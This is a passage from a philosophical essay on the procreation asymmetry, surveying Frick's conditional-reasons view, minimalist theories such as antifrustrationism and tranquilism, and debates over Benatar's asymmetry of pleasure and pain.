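In the first statement, the couple have a reason only once they create someone. This doesn't help with a child who would have Tay-Sachs disease, Frick's example of an illness that makes a life irredeemably miserable. Before the child exists there is no reason, and afterwards nobody can act on it. In the second statement, the couple have the reason from the start, and it covers the whole conditional. Philosophers call this a wide-scope reason, and Frick calls this one the Threshold Requirement.

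The couple can comply with this conditional reason by having no child or by having one whose life is worth living, so they fail only if they create a child whose life is not worth living. But this doesn't yet give them a plain reason not to create such a child, because the reason applies to the conditional as a whole, not to either of its parts.

A reason to make a conditional true may not be a reason to make its second part true, even when its first part is true. Necessarily, if there is water in a glass, there is something in the glass. But a glass with water in it doesn't necessarily have something in it, since it could have been empty. Similarly, a man who intends to rob a bank perhaps has a reason to ensure that, if he intends to rob it, he gets a gun. He doesn't thereby have a reason to get a gun, because he could give up the robbery.

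Frick follows the philosopher Patricia Greenspan in allowing the reason to be detached only when one part of the conditional is beyond the agent's control. Given a reason to ensure that, if you do one thing, you do another, he accepts two rules:

1. If you can no longer avoid doing the first thing, you have a reason to do the second.
2. If you can't do the second thing, you have a reason not to do the first.

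Once a child exists, her parents can no longer avoid having created her, so by the first rule they have a reason to make her life worth living. If a child's life would be miserable whatever anyone did, the second rule gives the couple a reason not to create her. Neither rule gives them a reason to create a happy child, because a childless couple already complies with both. The robber likewise has no reason to buy a gun, because while he can still choose whether to buy one, he can also abandon his plan.

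A life barely worth living would satisfy the Threshold Requirement, but parents should usually aim higher. Frick therefore adds that a standard can be met to different degrees. Suppose a pregnant woman can have a simple procedure, with no drawbacks, that would make her child's life very happy instead of moderately happy. She has a reason to have the procedure, but only because it would give a better life to a child who is going to exist. This reason doesn't count in favour of having a child. Frick deals with the non-identity problem by saying something similar about choosing which of two different people to create.

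### Are lives like promises?

Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, argues that the analogies don't support the asymmetry. Suppose you are going to bring a friend some cookies. Promising to do so beforehand often does no additional good, so even someone who thinks that we should always promote the good will see no reason to promise in those cases. Breaking a promise, however, causes disappointment and damages trust. When promising would do some good, such as cheering your friend up on a terrible morning, there is a reason to promise. A happy life is good for the person who lives it, so it is unlike a promise that adds nothing.

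Aaron thinks the comparison with justice fails as well. Perhaps injustice is bad and just treatment is only the absence of injustice, in which case adding people who treat one another justly adds nothing good. Or perhaps principles of justice apply only to people who take part in a shared practice, as John Rawls's theory suggests. Existing outsiders would then have no reason of justice to join, so they are in the same position as people who might be created.

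He also observes that justice and happiness differ even for people who already exist. If some happy and just people could live longer, their additional happiness would be a reason to extend their lives, but their continued just treatment of one another would not. This is a serious difficulty for the analogy, because Frick needs a value that works like well-being for existing people but gives no reason to create new ones.

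Another of Aaron's objections concerns the claim that a standard can be met to a higher degree. Frick argues that when hiring one of two workers, you have a reason to choose the one who would be more adequately paid, even if hiring the other would do just as much good. Aaron imagines two graphic designers in different countries. One would take home 4,000 dollars for a job and the other 5,000, both clearly adequate. Each would buy the same computer, which costs 2,000 dollars in the first designer's country and 3,000 in the second's, leaving each with 2,000 dollars. In Aaron's experience, people think it doesn't matter which of them you hire. This suggests that better pay is worth choosing because of the good it does, and a defender of promotion can say the same about happier lives.

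Frick could reasonably reply that he uses the analogies to show that a pattern is familiar, not to prove that procreation follows it. But if the pattern is familiar only from cases in which no good goes unrealised, its familiarity does little to make the happy child's case less puzzling.

### Does the conditional explain anything?

Bykvist and Campbell accept that the Threshold Requirement and the two rules give the expected answers. But they object that the theory gets these answers only by appealing to a further, unexplained asymmetry that amounts to a restatement of the original one.

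Aaron shows that the same logic could easily support the opposite conclusion. Suppose we also had a reason to make it false that, if we create a person, we do not make her happy. A conditional of this kind is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so we would have to create a person and make her happy. This principle mirrors Frick's, and together they would give us reasons to create happy people as well as reasons not to create miserable ones. Logic alone gives us no grounds for accepting one and rejecting the other.

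Frick would presumably say that we should reject the mirror image because nobody's interests are at stake when a happy person is never created. But then the reason for rejecting it comes from the argument about Sam, and the conditional only restates that argument's conclusion.

The second rule is also too narrow. Aaron points out that it applies only when failure to meet the standard is unalterable, whereas the asymmetry should also cover cases where failure is merely foreseeable. For example, a couple might be able to bring up a child well but know that they will neglect her so badly that her life will be miserable. They surely have a reason not to have her, but this doesn't follow from the rule, because they could look after her.

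Frick holds that we can't create happy people for their own sake but can avoid creating miserable people for theirs. Aaron distinguishes two meanings of acting for someone's sake. If it just means being moved by what would be good or bad for her, we can do it for the happy child too. If it requires that she exist, we can't do it for the miserable child whom we decide not to create.

### Chappell's objections

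Chappell thinks that Frick conflates the idea that we should care about people as individuals, not as interchangeable containers for well-being, with the idea that we should care about a person's well-being only on condition that she exists. Frick's objection to the teleological picture supports the first idea, but the asymmetry needs the second. A utilitarian could value each person's happiness separately, for that person's sake, and still think it good to create more people whose happiness matters in this way.

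Chappell also questions the last step of Frick's argument about Sam, that we have no reason to create Sam because Sam's absence gives us nothing to lament. This follows only if there is something to lament whenever we fail to bring about something we had reason to bring about. When nobody creates a miserable child, there is no one to be relieved for, as McMahan pointed out to Benatar, yet there was a reason not to create her. Frick's explanation is that this reason comes from the world in which she exists and suffers. Chappell asks why a reason to create Sam can't similarly come from the world in which Sam exists and flourishes.

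This objection is the most damaging, because the rest of the theory depends on the step it attacks. Someone could defend the step by holding that moral reasons are always reasons not to let somebody down, but that position is very close to the view that all morality consists of complaints, and has the same trouble with choices that have no victim.

Chappell also finds the promise analogy bleak. Even keeping a promise leaves things morally no better than if you had never made it. If lives are like this, a person's life can count against creating her but never in favour. He thinks this disrespects the value of humanity. Frick has a partial answer, since he holds that people who exist matter in their own right and that there is always some reason to make a child better off, however well off she already is. He also argues that the survival of humanity can matter apart from the happiness of future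 people. Still, on his view, how good those people's lives would be for them gives no reason to prefer a flourishing planet to an empty one.

### Lives that would be better shorter

Ralf Bader agrees with Frick that the value of well-being depends on the person's existence, but he explains the case against creating miserable people differently. He argues in *The asymmetry* that existence and non-existence can't be compared, because never existing has no value for a person, not even a value of zero. On his view, it isn't better to create a happy person than to create nobody, and there is no reason to do it. By the same argument, it isn't worse to create a miserable person, so Bader needs something else to rule that out.

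He finds it by comparing a miserable life with shorter versions of itself. Suppose a child would live for ten years at −4 units a year, a total of −40. Five years of that life would total −20, and two and a half years −10. However short we make it, an even shorter version would be better, and the series approaches no life at all. Now imagine someone who can end the life at any moment and is committed to doing so whenever that would make it better. She could never let it begin, because at any moment after the beginning she would already have stopped it. Bader concludes that we shouldn't start something if we ought to prevent all its effects from unfolding.

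Happy lives pass this test. It may always be better for a happy life to go on, but being committed to prolonging it doesn't require anyone to start it. For miserable lives that begin well, Bader adjusts the test by comparing each shortened version with the complete life. A life with five years at 2 units and then ten years at −3 also fails, because its total is −20 and stopping at any earlier point would be better than letting it run to its end.

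Bader's account does better than Frick's at explaining why misery in particular counts against creating someone, since the same fact makes the life miserable and rules out creating it. But it relies on some unusual assumptions, including that a life has no shortest possible length. Some readers may also find it odd that, on this account, creating a child who will live in agony is wrong because of a kind of inconsistency in the agent. Its explanation of why there is no reason to create happy people depends entirely on the claim that existence can't be compared with non-existence from any point of view. Anyone who thinks a world can be impersonally better because it contains flourishing people will reject that claim.

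Tamras (2025), in *Well-being, procreative reasons and normative background conditions*, suggests that a possible child's well-being is a background condition that can enable, disable or strengthen other reasons, but is not itself a reason for or against creating the child. Suppose a couple want a child because their daughter would love a sibling. On this view, the daughter's wish is a reason to have the child if the child would have a good life, and the better that life would be, the stronger the reason. If the child would be miserable, her wish does not count in favour of having the child.

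This explains why happiness seems relevant to having children although it doesn't oblige anyone to have them. The other half of the asymmetry is harder to explain. Disabling the reasons in favour of having a miserable child leaves the couple with no good reason to have him, but it doesn't give them a reason not to. Tamras admits that the account doesn't fully establish a reason against creating miserable lives, and suggests ways of extending it.

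### Desires we don't yet have

Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, looks for the same pattern outside morality. In a case adapted from Parfit, Mary is considering trying a new recreational drug. She doesn't want it now, but if she tries it, she will become addicted and want it intensely every morning. If her dealer tells her she won't be able to afford it, she has a reason not to try it. But if he tells her he can supply it free for as long as she likes, the fact that her new desire would be satisfied doesn't seem to be a reason to acquire that desire.

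Li stipulates that the unsatisfied desire would cause Mary no displeasure, to rule out the explanation that she is only avoiding an unpleasant craving. He still thinks that she has a reason not to acquire the desire, although he grants that others may disagree.

Li finds a similar pattern in belief. Jane is considering buying a book about how much a cloud weighs. She knows nothing about the subject and knows that she will believe whatever the book says. If a reliable bookseller tells her that the book is wrong, she has a reason not to buy it, even though she will have forgotten his warning by the time she reads it. If he tells her that it is right, that alone seems to give her no reason to buy it.

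Frick's theory can't explain all three patterns, because it appeals to the moral status of persons, and desires and beliefs have none. Li proposes a more general principle. If an action would make things worse once you had done it, that is a reason not to do it, but if it would make things better only once you had done it, that is not a reason to do it.

Li illustrates the principle with actualism, on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for people who actually exist. Suppose Abed's life will be worth 100 units whatever you do, and you can create Bing with a life worth 100, create her with a life worth −100, or not create her. If you don't create her, the three outcomes are equally good, because Abed, the only actual person, does equally well in each. If you create her and she is happy, that outcome is better than her not existing. If you create her and she is miserable,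 it is worse. Actualism by itself would make your reasons depend on what you went on to do, but on Li's principle they stay fixed. You have a reason not to create Bing if she would be miserable and no reason to create her if she would be happy. Li thinks that other theories with the same structure would also work.

Li defends treating the two cases differently by comparing creating reasons for one's own actions by performing them to money laundering. A government agency shouldn't be able to authorise its activities after the fact, but there is no harm in letting it create limits on itself. The comparison explains why we distrust people who act first and find their justification later. It is less convincing when applied to a happy child, because her happiness would not be an excuse that her parents had made up.

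Aaron raises a difficulty for such parallels. Suppose you could make a person who can't scratch his own nose want you to scratch it. Satisfying this desire would leave him no better off than if he had never had it, so there is no reason to create it. But if learning an instrument would be good for a child, Aaron thinks there is a reason to awaken her desire to play. Li would say that any such reason comes from the value of music, not from satisfying the desire. But the friendships and achievements in a happy life seem to be valuable in the same way, and then they should count in favour of creating that life. One could keep the parallel with Mary's drug by claiming, roughly as Christoph Fehige does, that even the best life offers only satisfied desires, and that it would have been no loss if those desires had never arisen.

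## The view that a missed good is never bad in itself

Fehige's claim about desires applies to people who exist as well as to people who might have existed. If it is right, the couple's unconceived child misses nothing, and neither does the friend who never gets his book, as long as he didn't want it and spent a contented evening without it. On this minimalist view, the absence of a pleasure is bad for someone only if she suffers from it or wants what she lacks.

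Defenders of the deprivation view and the conditional-reasons view usually agree that a happy life is good for the person who lives it, but they struggle to explain why this gives nobody a reason to create her. Minimalists avoid this problem by denying that anything in the life is good in itself, but they then have to explain away much of what people ordinarily believe about death, joy and flourishing.

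### Kate and the red tree

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that having a satisfied preference and not having that preference at all are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this view antifrustrationism.

Suppose we paint a tree red and give Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red. Her new preference is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that we have done her any good. If we had given her the pill and left the tree green, she would have a frustrated preference, which on Fehige's view is worse than not having the preference at all.

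Vinding, in *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, quotes Peter Singer's comparison of preferences to entries in a moral ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. A person with 100 equally strong preferences therefore scores 0 if all are satisfied and −1 if one is frustrated, and nobody can score above 0. Karlsen (2013) reports in *Is God Our Benefactor?* that Fehige assigns the maximum level of welfare to anyone whose preferences are all satisfied, to anything that has no preferences, such as a stone, and to people who never exist. Fehige's slogan, which is close to Narveson's, is "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers".

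Kate's case is persuasive partly because the colour of a tree gives her no pleasure. Suppose the pill had made her delight in trees, so that she enjoyed every walk to work. Many people would say that we had done her some good. Fehige can reply that this is just another satisfied preference, but his opponents will say that the delight is good as well as wanted. His argument therefore depends on the assumption that only preferences count. In *Preferences*, the collection that contains the paper, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say they believe that welfare is all about preferences, and acknowledge that some people now regard this view as unsound and old-fashioned.

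### A mind with nothing to improve

Lukas Gloor gives experiences the same structure that Fehige gives preferences. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for people and only pain is bad, usually place experiences on a scale that runs from bad through neutral to good. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) proposes a scale on which a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving, which he defines as a conscious need to change something about the experience. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. Intense pleasure, deep absorption in music and quiet meditation can all be free of cravings, and if they are, they are equally good. Gloor takes the idea from Buddhism and Epicurus.

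Cravings differ from preferences, which people have even when asleep. Suppose an office worker longs to be at the beach, and then a colleague starts an enjoyable conversation that makes him forget about it. He never gets to the beach, but nothing about his experience troubles him any more. Gloor considers this as good as going to the beach, because the problem was the craving itself, not the failure to satisfy it. The theories also differ on Nagel's man whose friends betray him behind his back. If he wanted loyal friends, he has a frustrated preference, but according to tranquilism, nothing is wrong with his experience as long as he doesn't know.

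On this theory, even pain is bad only if the person wants it to stop. Gloor mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. He still values pleasure as a means, because it fills people's attention and crowds out the small discomforts and worries that trouble them most of the time.

One objection is that longing can be enjoyable, as when someone happily plans a holiday. Gloor replies that the planner already feels good and has no need for her present feelings to change, so she is looking forward to the holiday without craving it.

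To show that pleasure is optional, Gloor imagines someone lying half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. She learns that a minute's walk through the cold would give her two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life, but that she would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine for her to stay in bed. He is surely right, but a hedonist can agree. People may pass up pleasures of their own without making a moral mistake, as the person who skipped the chocolate bar did. It doesn't follow that they would have gained nothing.

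### Any good can become the lack of a bad

Antifrustrationism and tranquilism belong to a larger family of minimalist theories. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, defines these as theories on which one thing is better than another solely because it involves less of what is bad, such as cravings, disturbances, pain, frustrated preferences or unmet needs. Things like friendship and knowledge can still have great value on these theories, but only because they prevent or relieve bads.

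Vinding extends minimalism to objective list theories, which hold that things such as health, knowledge and autonomy are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A minimalist can restate each good on the list as the absence of something bad. Ill health then counts as bad, and complete health brings a person at most to an untroubled level.

Replacing a list of goods with a list of the corresponding bads often makes no difference to comparisons within a life. Suppose someone's health is 8 on a scale of 10. An ordinary theory might give her 8 units of good, and a minimalist theory 2 units of bad, but on both theories a complete cure would make her 2 units better off. The theories disagree when we compare her life with no life, because 8 units of good are better than nothing and 2 units of bad are worse. So we can't use ordinary judgements about better and worse health to decide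 which theory is correct. We would need cases about death and creating people, which are the ones in dispute. Vinding aims to draw attention to minimalist lists and does not argue that they are better than the usual ones.

### The asymmetry without a condition about existence

All of these theories imply both halves of the procreation asymmetry. A child with no frustrated preferences, cravings or other bads would score 0, the same as if she had never existed, so her happiness gives nobody a reason to create her. A miserable child would score far below 0, so there is a reason not to create her.

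This explanation doesn't depend on who exists. Chappell asked why Roberts counts losses only for people who exist but doesn't limit gains in the same way. A minimalist doesn't need such a rule, because adding joy to an already untroubled life doesn't count either. McMahan's parity argument also fails against this view, because minimalists deny that a happy life is good in itself for the person who lives it.

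The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that any good argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good. Vinding answers that some theories of well-being, including minimalist ones, support the first conclusion and rule out the second. This refutes MacAskill's claim about "any" good argument, but it doesn't show that one of these theories is true.

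MacAskill also imagines happy children who already exist staying happy and going on to live rewarding lives, and finds it intuitive that the world is at least a little better because they exist. Vinding objects that this blurs the difference between starting a life and continuing one. Once the children exist, they have interests that an early death would thwart, so one can value their futures without thinking it good to create them. This is a fair criticism of the example, but only minimalists who count thwarted interests as bad can make it. On tranquilism, the children's future happiness adds nothing in itself, even though they are already alive.

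The minimalist explanation also implies more than the asymmetry does. Any child in the real world will sometimes suffer, and minimalists hold that her happiness can't make up for it. So there is always a reason against having a child, much as in Benatar's antinatalism.

McMahan's birth control case is a problem for minimalists too, because the long happy life contains slightly more pain in total than the two years of agony. A minimalist could say that agony is far worse than the same quantity of mild pain spread over a lifetime. That helps if the totals ignore this difference, but if they already account for it, the long happy life is still worse on the minimalist view.

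### What a life contains and what it does

Jesper Ryberg and Gustaf Arrhenius objected to Fehige's theory on similar grounds. Antifrustrationism implies that a one-year life with every preference satisfied is as good as a 100-year life with every preference satisfied. It also implies that the one-year life is better than a 100-year life with all but one preference satisfied, and that the latter is not worth living.

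Ajantaival replies that the objection leaves out what a life does for others. A person who lives for a century can comfort friends, cure diseases and bring up children who help others. These effects are often a much larger part of a life's value than how it feels to live it. So the near-perfect century could be far more valuable than the perfect year, even though all its value lies in reducing bads. He suspects that people who insist that lives can be worth living are thinking partly of these effects, even when asked to assume that all else is equal.

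To test this, Ajantaival imagines a sealed black box that affects nothing outside itself. On a minimalist theory, the box can't have positive value, whatever it contains. He doesn't think it is necessarily counterintuitive to prefer a perfect year, or even non-existence, to an imperfect century in complete isolation. He compares the isolated century to life in an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like but cuts them off from the world.

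However, people may reject the machine because life in it is an illusion, and an isolated life need not be an illusion. The last person on Earth might spend decades gardening, reading and playing music, with one lasting disappointment. She can't help anyone, so the reply about effects on others doesn't apply, and the minimalist view implies that it would have been better if she had never lived. Many people will find that hard to accept.

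The reply also works less well for humanity as a whole than for individuals. A doctor's life can do enough good to outweigh its own troubles, because her patients would suffer without her. But if nobody had existed, there would have been no patients either. The good that people do for each other can therefore justify adding a helpful person to a world full of problems, but it can't make the existence of people in general better than their absence. To defend that claim, a minimalist would have to show that people prevent more suffering than they undergo or cause, perhaps by helping other animals.

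### A painless death

Suppose the woman who dies at 30 is contented and dies in her sleep, without pain or warning. On the deprivation account, she loses 40 good years. On tranquilism, no experience is good in itself, so missing out on one can't be bad in itself. Gloor notes that his definition doesn't directly cover unconsciousness, but he thinks the natural extension is to count it among the best states.

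He argues that this makes the Epicurean position on death consistent. The deprivation account is a strong reply to Epicurus if the goodness of a life is its pleasures minus its pains. But Epicurus wrote that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. If Epicurus was right, death takes away nothing that the woman needs.

Tranquilism reaches the Epicurean conclusion for a different reason, though. The argument that we do not exist when we are dead applies only to death, whereas tranquilism applies equally to a living person who contentedly goes without a pleasure. Other minimalists reject the Epicurean conclusion. If the woman wanted to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up, death frustrates those preferences, and antifrustrationists can count this frustration against her death even though she never feels it. This table compares these views with the deprivation view.

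| View | The contented woman dies painlessly at 30 | The contented friend never gets the book | The couple don't have a happy child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation view | Bad for her | Bad for him, though only slightly | Not bad |
| Antifrustrationism | Bad in so far as it frustrates her preferences | Bad only if it frustrates a preference of his | Not bad |
| Tranquilism | Not bad | Not bad | Not bad |
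| Minimalist list that includes premature death | Bad for her | Not bad unless he lacks something the list requires | Not bad |

The antifrustrationist's answer is vulnerable because living on can frustrate more preferences than dying. Suppose that dying at 30 would frustrate 20 of the woman's preferences. If she lived, she would satisfy those 20 but form 1,000 new ones, of which 50 would be frustrated. If all the preferences are equally strong, antifrustrationism implies that death is better for her, since dying would frustrate 20 preferences and living would frustrate 50. An antifrustrationist can reply that the preference to go on living is much stronger than most others. But then the harm of death depends on how much a person wanted to live, and it may be slight for someone who enjoyed each day without thinking about the future.

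Vinding proposes counting premature death as bad in itself. He points out that minimalists who do this may see far more harm in death than people with more optimistic theories do, and that they avoid the conclusion that an early death is always best for a person considered in isolation. However, this gives the expected answer without explaining it. Nagel thought that Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy did by dying at 82, and the obvious explanation is that Keats missed more good years. Minimalists can't say this, because on their view those years would have contained nothing good in itself. They could appeal to unfinished projects, but then the death of someone with few projects would again seem to matter less.

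Gloor responds differently, by limiting tranquilism to the value of experiences and allowing that people's goals may matter too. He accepts that the theory gives counterintuitive results about killing happy people who want to go on living, and thinks other reasons can override it. This is a reasonable defence of tranquilism as part of a larger theory. But if achieving a goal were good in itself, and not merely a way of avoiding frustration, the larger theory would no longer be minimalist.

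### More joy for people who are already content

Gloor doesn't deny that most people get more pleasure from pizza than from boiled potatoes, but he thinks this can be irrelevant. Someone absorbed in a meal of potatoes, with no thought of pizza and no wish for a richer taste, finds nothing wrong with her meal. It seems worse only to somebody comparing the two meals from outside. He makes the same point about John Stuart Mill's claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The fool, Gloor argues, doesn't notice that he lacks anything.

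Nagel's case of the brain-injured adult counts against this view, since most people pity the man even though he is contented. An antifrustrationist can reply that the injury frustrated ambitions he had before it. Gloor can add that these ambitions fall outside his theory, which is only about momentary experience. Neither reply applies to someone who was born with such limitations and could be cured, but who has never wanted anything more. If the cure would give her new joys without making her less troubled or more satisfied, neither theory gives any reason to provide it.

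The greatest human joys are harder to dismiss than the pleasure of pizza. Gloor considers a parent holding a newborn child and lovers reuniting after years apart. He suggests that these moments seem so valuable largely because of their place in a person's life, and that they would lose much of their appeal if somebody produced the same feelings by trickery and false memories. He may be right, but the false moments could keep some appeal. Many people would rather have an hour of false joy than an hour of dreamless sleep, whereas Gloor's theory ranks the two equally.

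He also replies, drawing on a suggestion by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, that the states people call neutral often contain mild boredom, worry or discomfort that they have learned to ignore. If so, people who compare joy with neutrality are comparing it with something slightly bad, and freedom from that trouble may account for some of joy's apparent advantage.

Vinding appeals to urgency. We would rush to send an ambulance to a person in agony, but we wouldn't rush to distribute a pill that made people who were already doing well even happier. He also imagines that technology has abolished suffering, and thinks we would then have fulfilled our main moral duty and could feel relieved. These examples make a good case for putting suffering first, but they don't show that extra happiness has no value, because something can be worth doing without being urgent. Karl Popper and David Pearce,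 whom Vinding quotes in support, give priority to suffering without denying that happiness has value.

Vinding's example of a bargain counts even more against minimalism. Suppose you could have ten years of the greatest possible happiness in return for a period of torture. Vinding thinks that many people would refuse any such bargain, and that even the most willing would accept no more than about a day of torture. That is about 3,650 days of happiness for each day of torture, which suggests that the worst suffering matters vastly more than the greatest happiness. But anyone who accepts even a minute of torture, instead of a painless sleep of the same length, is treating the happiness as worth something. A minimalist has to say either that this person is mistaken or that he accepts only because he already craves the happiness.

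### An empty world and a single pinprick

If a minimalist theory counts a pinprick as bad, it implies that an empty world is better than one in which a billion people love their lives and the only suffering is one person's pinprick. Adding another billion untroubled people would make no difference.

Gloor concedes that his theory may rank an empty world above a very happy one that contains a little suffering. Many philosophers regard this as reason enough to reject the view. Gloor replies that every theory about the value of populations has some counterintuitive results, so this one shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

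The most alarming version of the objection is that minimalists should want to destroy the world. Ajantaival answers that only a naive minimalist would pursue an empty world by any means. The aim is to reduce the total of bads over all time, and violence would probably backfire by destroying trust and cooperation. *Minimalist Axiologies* adds that some versions of the view treat violence or violation as bad in itself, and that others combine minimalism with duties that forbid it. Gloor likewise thinks that the goals of people already alive can count against shrinking a population.

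These are good reasons not to kill anyone, but they don't settle which of the two worlds is better. Chappell's case of the apple avoids these complications, if we add that one of the colonists will prick a finger. Eating the apple would kill nobody, break no trust and frustrate no existing person's goals. On a minimalist theory, the pricked finger is still a reason to eat it, and the colonists' flourishing lives are no reason not to. The colonists would do a great deal for each other, but this gives minimalists no reason to leave the apple uneaten, because any problems the colonists solved would never have arisen without them. People who think it would be wrong to eat the apple have a direct reason to reject minimalism.

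Minimalists respond by pointing to what follows from counting happiness as a good that can make up for suffering. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Arrhenius's Very Repugnant Conclusion adds people in torment to the larger population. Suppose a million people have lives worth 100 each, a total of 100 million. Compare them with a million people at −1,000 each and two billion at 1 each, a total of one billion. On a theory that simply adds up welfare, the world with a million tormented people is ten times as good. Ajantaival notes that every minimalist theory avoids this result, because no number of slightly happy lives can make up for the torment. MacAskill has called this result the strongest objection to the theory he favours.

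But one can avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion without accepting minimalism. Popper held that pleasure can't outweigh pain, especially when the pain is one person's and the pleasure another's. Someone could limit this to severe suffering, holding that happiness can make up for a pinprick but never for torture. She could then prefer the flourishing colony to an empty world and still refuse to accept a million tormented people for the sake of two billion slightly happy ones. But she would find it hard to explain where happiness stops being able to make up for pain, since pains differ by small degrees and any exact boundary between a pinprick and torture would look arbitrary.

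## Does the goodness of a thing make its absence bad?

Minimalists can easily deny that missed happiness is bad, because they don't think happiness is good in itself. Benatar's position is harder to defend because he holds that pleasure is good but that its absence is bad only if it deprives somebody. Some of his critics think this combination contradicts the meanings of "good" and "bad". If they are right, his position is false regardless of our intuitions about having children or uninhabited planets.

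### Defining good by way of better

Philosophers who study the logic of value often define "good" and "bad" in terms of "better than". Albert Brogan and, later, G. H. von Wright did this by comparing a state of affairs with its negation, the state of affairs in which it doesn't hold. On their negation definition, a state is good if and only if it is better than its negation, and bad if and only if its negation is better.

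Take the couple who decide not to have a child, and suppose that the child's life would have contained 20 more units of good than of bad. If that happiness would have been good, two steps show that its absence is bad:

1. The child's happiness is good, so it is better than its absence.
2. The negation of the absence is the happiness, which is better, so the absence is bad.

The same steps work for any good. On the negation definition, every missed good is therefore bad, including the forgotten book.

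Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa measured value from a neutral point instead. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, sets out their definitions formally. Two states have the same value if neither is better than the other, and a state is indifferent if it has the same value as its negation. If only pleasure and pain matter, for example, the existence of a pebble is indifferent as long as it affects nobody. A state is neutral if it has the same value as some indifferent state, good if it is better than some indifferent state, and bad if it is worse than one.

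On this neutral-point definition, the child's happiness is still good, because it is better than the existence of the pebble. The absence of that happiness contains no pleasure or pain, so it has the same value as the existence of the pebble and is neutral. But it is not indifferent, because it is worse than its negation, the child's happiness.

| | Negation definition | Neutral-point definition |
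|---|---|---|
| The child's happiness | Good | Good |
| The absence of that happiness | Bad | Neutral |
| Is the absence worse than the happiness? | Yes | Yes |

The neutral-point definition is closer to ordinary speech. On the negation definition, the absence of headaches on a barren planet is good, since headaches would be worse, but few people would count it among the good things in the universe. The two definitions still give the same result in the last row of the table. Someone who uses the neutral-point definition can say that the child's absence is not bad, but not that it is no worse than the child's happiness, which is what Benatar needs.

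### Bradley's argument

Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm relies on two comparisons. When someone never exists, the absence of pain is better than the pain she would have had, but the pleasure she would have had is not better than its absence. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

Bradley (2010), in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, argues that Benatar's claim about pleasure is incoherent. If pleasure is good, then on the negation definition it is better than its absence, which Benatar denies.

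On the neutral-point definition, the contradiction follows from Chisholm and Sosa's theorem T27, according to which any good state is better than any state that is not good. A good state is better than some indifferent state, so it lies above the neutral point. A state that is not good is not better than any indifferent state, so it lies at or below the neutral point. The good state is therefore better. The child's happiness is good, and Benatar agrees that its absence is not good, so T27 implies that the happiness is better than its absence.

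Bradley reaches the same result from the definition of "same value". Benatar denies that pleasure is better than its absence, and presumably doesn't think it is worse. So the two have the same value, and since the absence is not good, pleasure isn't good either. Bradley concludes that Benatar would need new definitions for all the basic terms of value, and that his argument "is far more radical than he realizes".

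Bradley writes about what is good, while Benatar is concerned with what is good for the person. Draper points out that Benatar takes no position on whether a happy life makes the world better. Bradley thinks this doesn't matter, because "good" and "good for someone" follow the same logic. But if he is right, his argument also counts against McMahan and Parfit, who hold that a life can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. They could answer that a good life is above neutral for the person who lives it, but that never existing has no value for her at all, not even neutral value.

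### Can Benatar escape the contradiction?

Draper reports that Benatar replied to the argument from the negation definition by setting aside cases where nobody exists and counting only absences of pleasure that deprive someone. Benatar agrees that these absences are bad, so pleasure can be good in the sense the definition requires, but this implies nothing about the couple's decision.

Ordinary language gives this reply some support. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) argues that calling something good always compares it with something else, often a standard that is obvious from the context. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that things would have gone worse had you forgotten it. Benatar can choose existing without pleasure as his standard for pleasure. But if he made the same choice for pain, "pain is bad" would mean only that being in pain is worse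 than existing without pain, which gives him no basis for claiming that it is good if a miserable child never exists. He therefore needs different standards for pleasure and pain, and the definition of "good" does not justify the difference.

Another possible escape is to say that the absence of pleasure has no value when nobody exists, not even a value of zero. Benatar has written that such absent pleasures "are no states of a person at all". Zimmerman argues, for reasons unrelated to population ethics, that some states may have no intrinsic value. Suppose a pleasure's value is its intensity multiplied by its duration. Then the fact that Smith is pleased at intensity 10 has no value of its own, because it leaves out how long the pleasure lasts. The pleasure is worth 50 if it lasts for 5 units of time and 200 if it lasts for 20.

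Zimmerman therefore revises the definitions so that one state can be better than another, or have the same value, only if both have some value. T27 then has exceptions, because a good state is not better than a state with no value, even though the state with no value is not good. So Benatar could say without contradiction that pleasure is good but not better than its absence.

Bradley anticipates this reply and argues that it applies equally to pain. Suppose a couple are thinking of having a child called John. If they don't, John gets no pleasure and no pain. If the absence of his pleasure has no value because it is not a state of any person, the absence of his pain has no value for the same reason. The absence of pain then can't be better than the pain would have been, as Benatar's antinatalism requires. Zimmerman's reasons don't help Benatar here, because they concern states that leave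 out something relevant to their value, and the absence of John's pleasure is described as completely as the absence of his pain.

Benatar could instead say that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Bradley notes that Benatar doesn't discuss incomparability. He objects that pain is comparable with its absence, and that there seems to be no reason to treat pleasure differently except that Benatar's view requires it. He also doubts that absences have a separate scale of value.

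Bradley then argues that pleasure must be comparable with its absence, because absent pleasure is comparable with absent pain, absent pain with pain, and pain with pleasure. This doesn't follow. A friendship and a work of art may both be better than a toothache without being comparable with each other. Similarly, pleasure and its absence could both be better than pain even if neither can be ranked against the other. So Bradley's best objection is that the appeal to incomparability is arbitrary. Draper, who thinks that a happy life and never existing are incomparable, tries to answer this objection by claiming that only pleasure's value depends on its subject's existing.

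### Sick and Healthy

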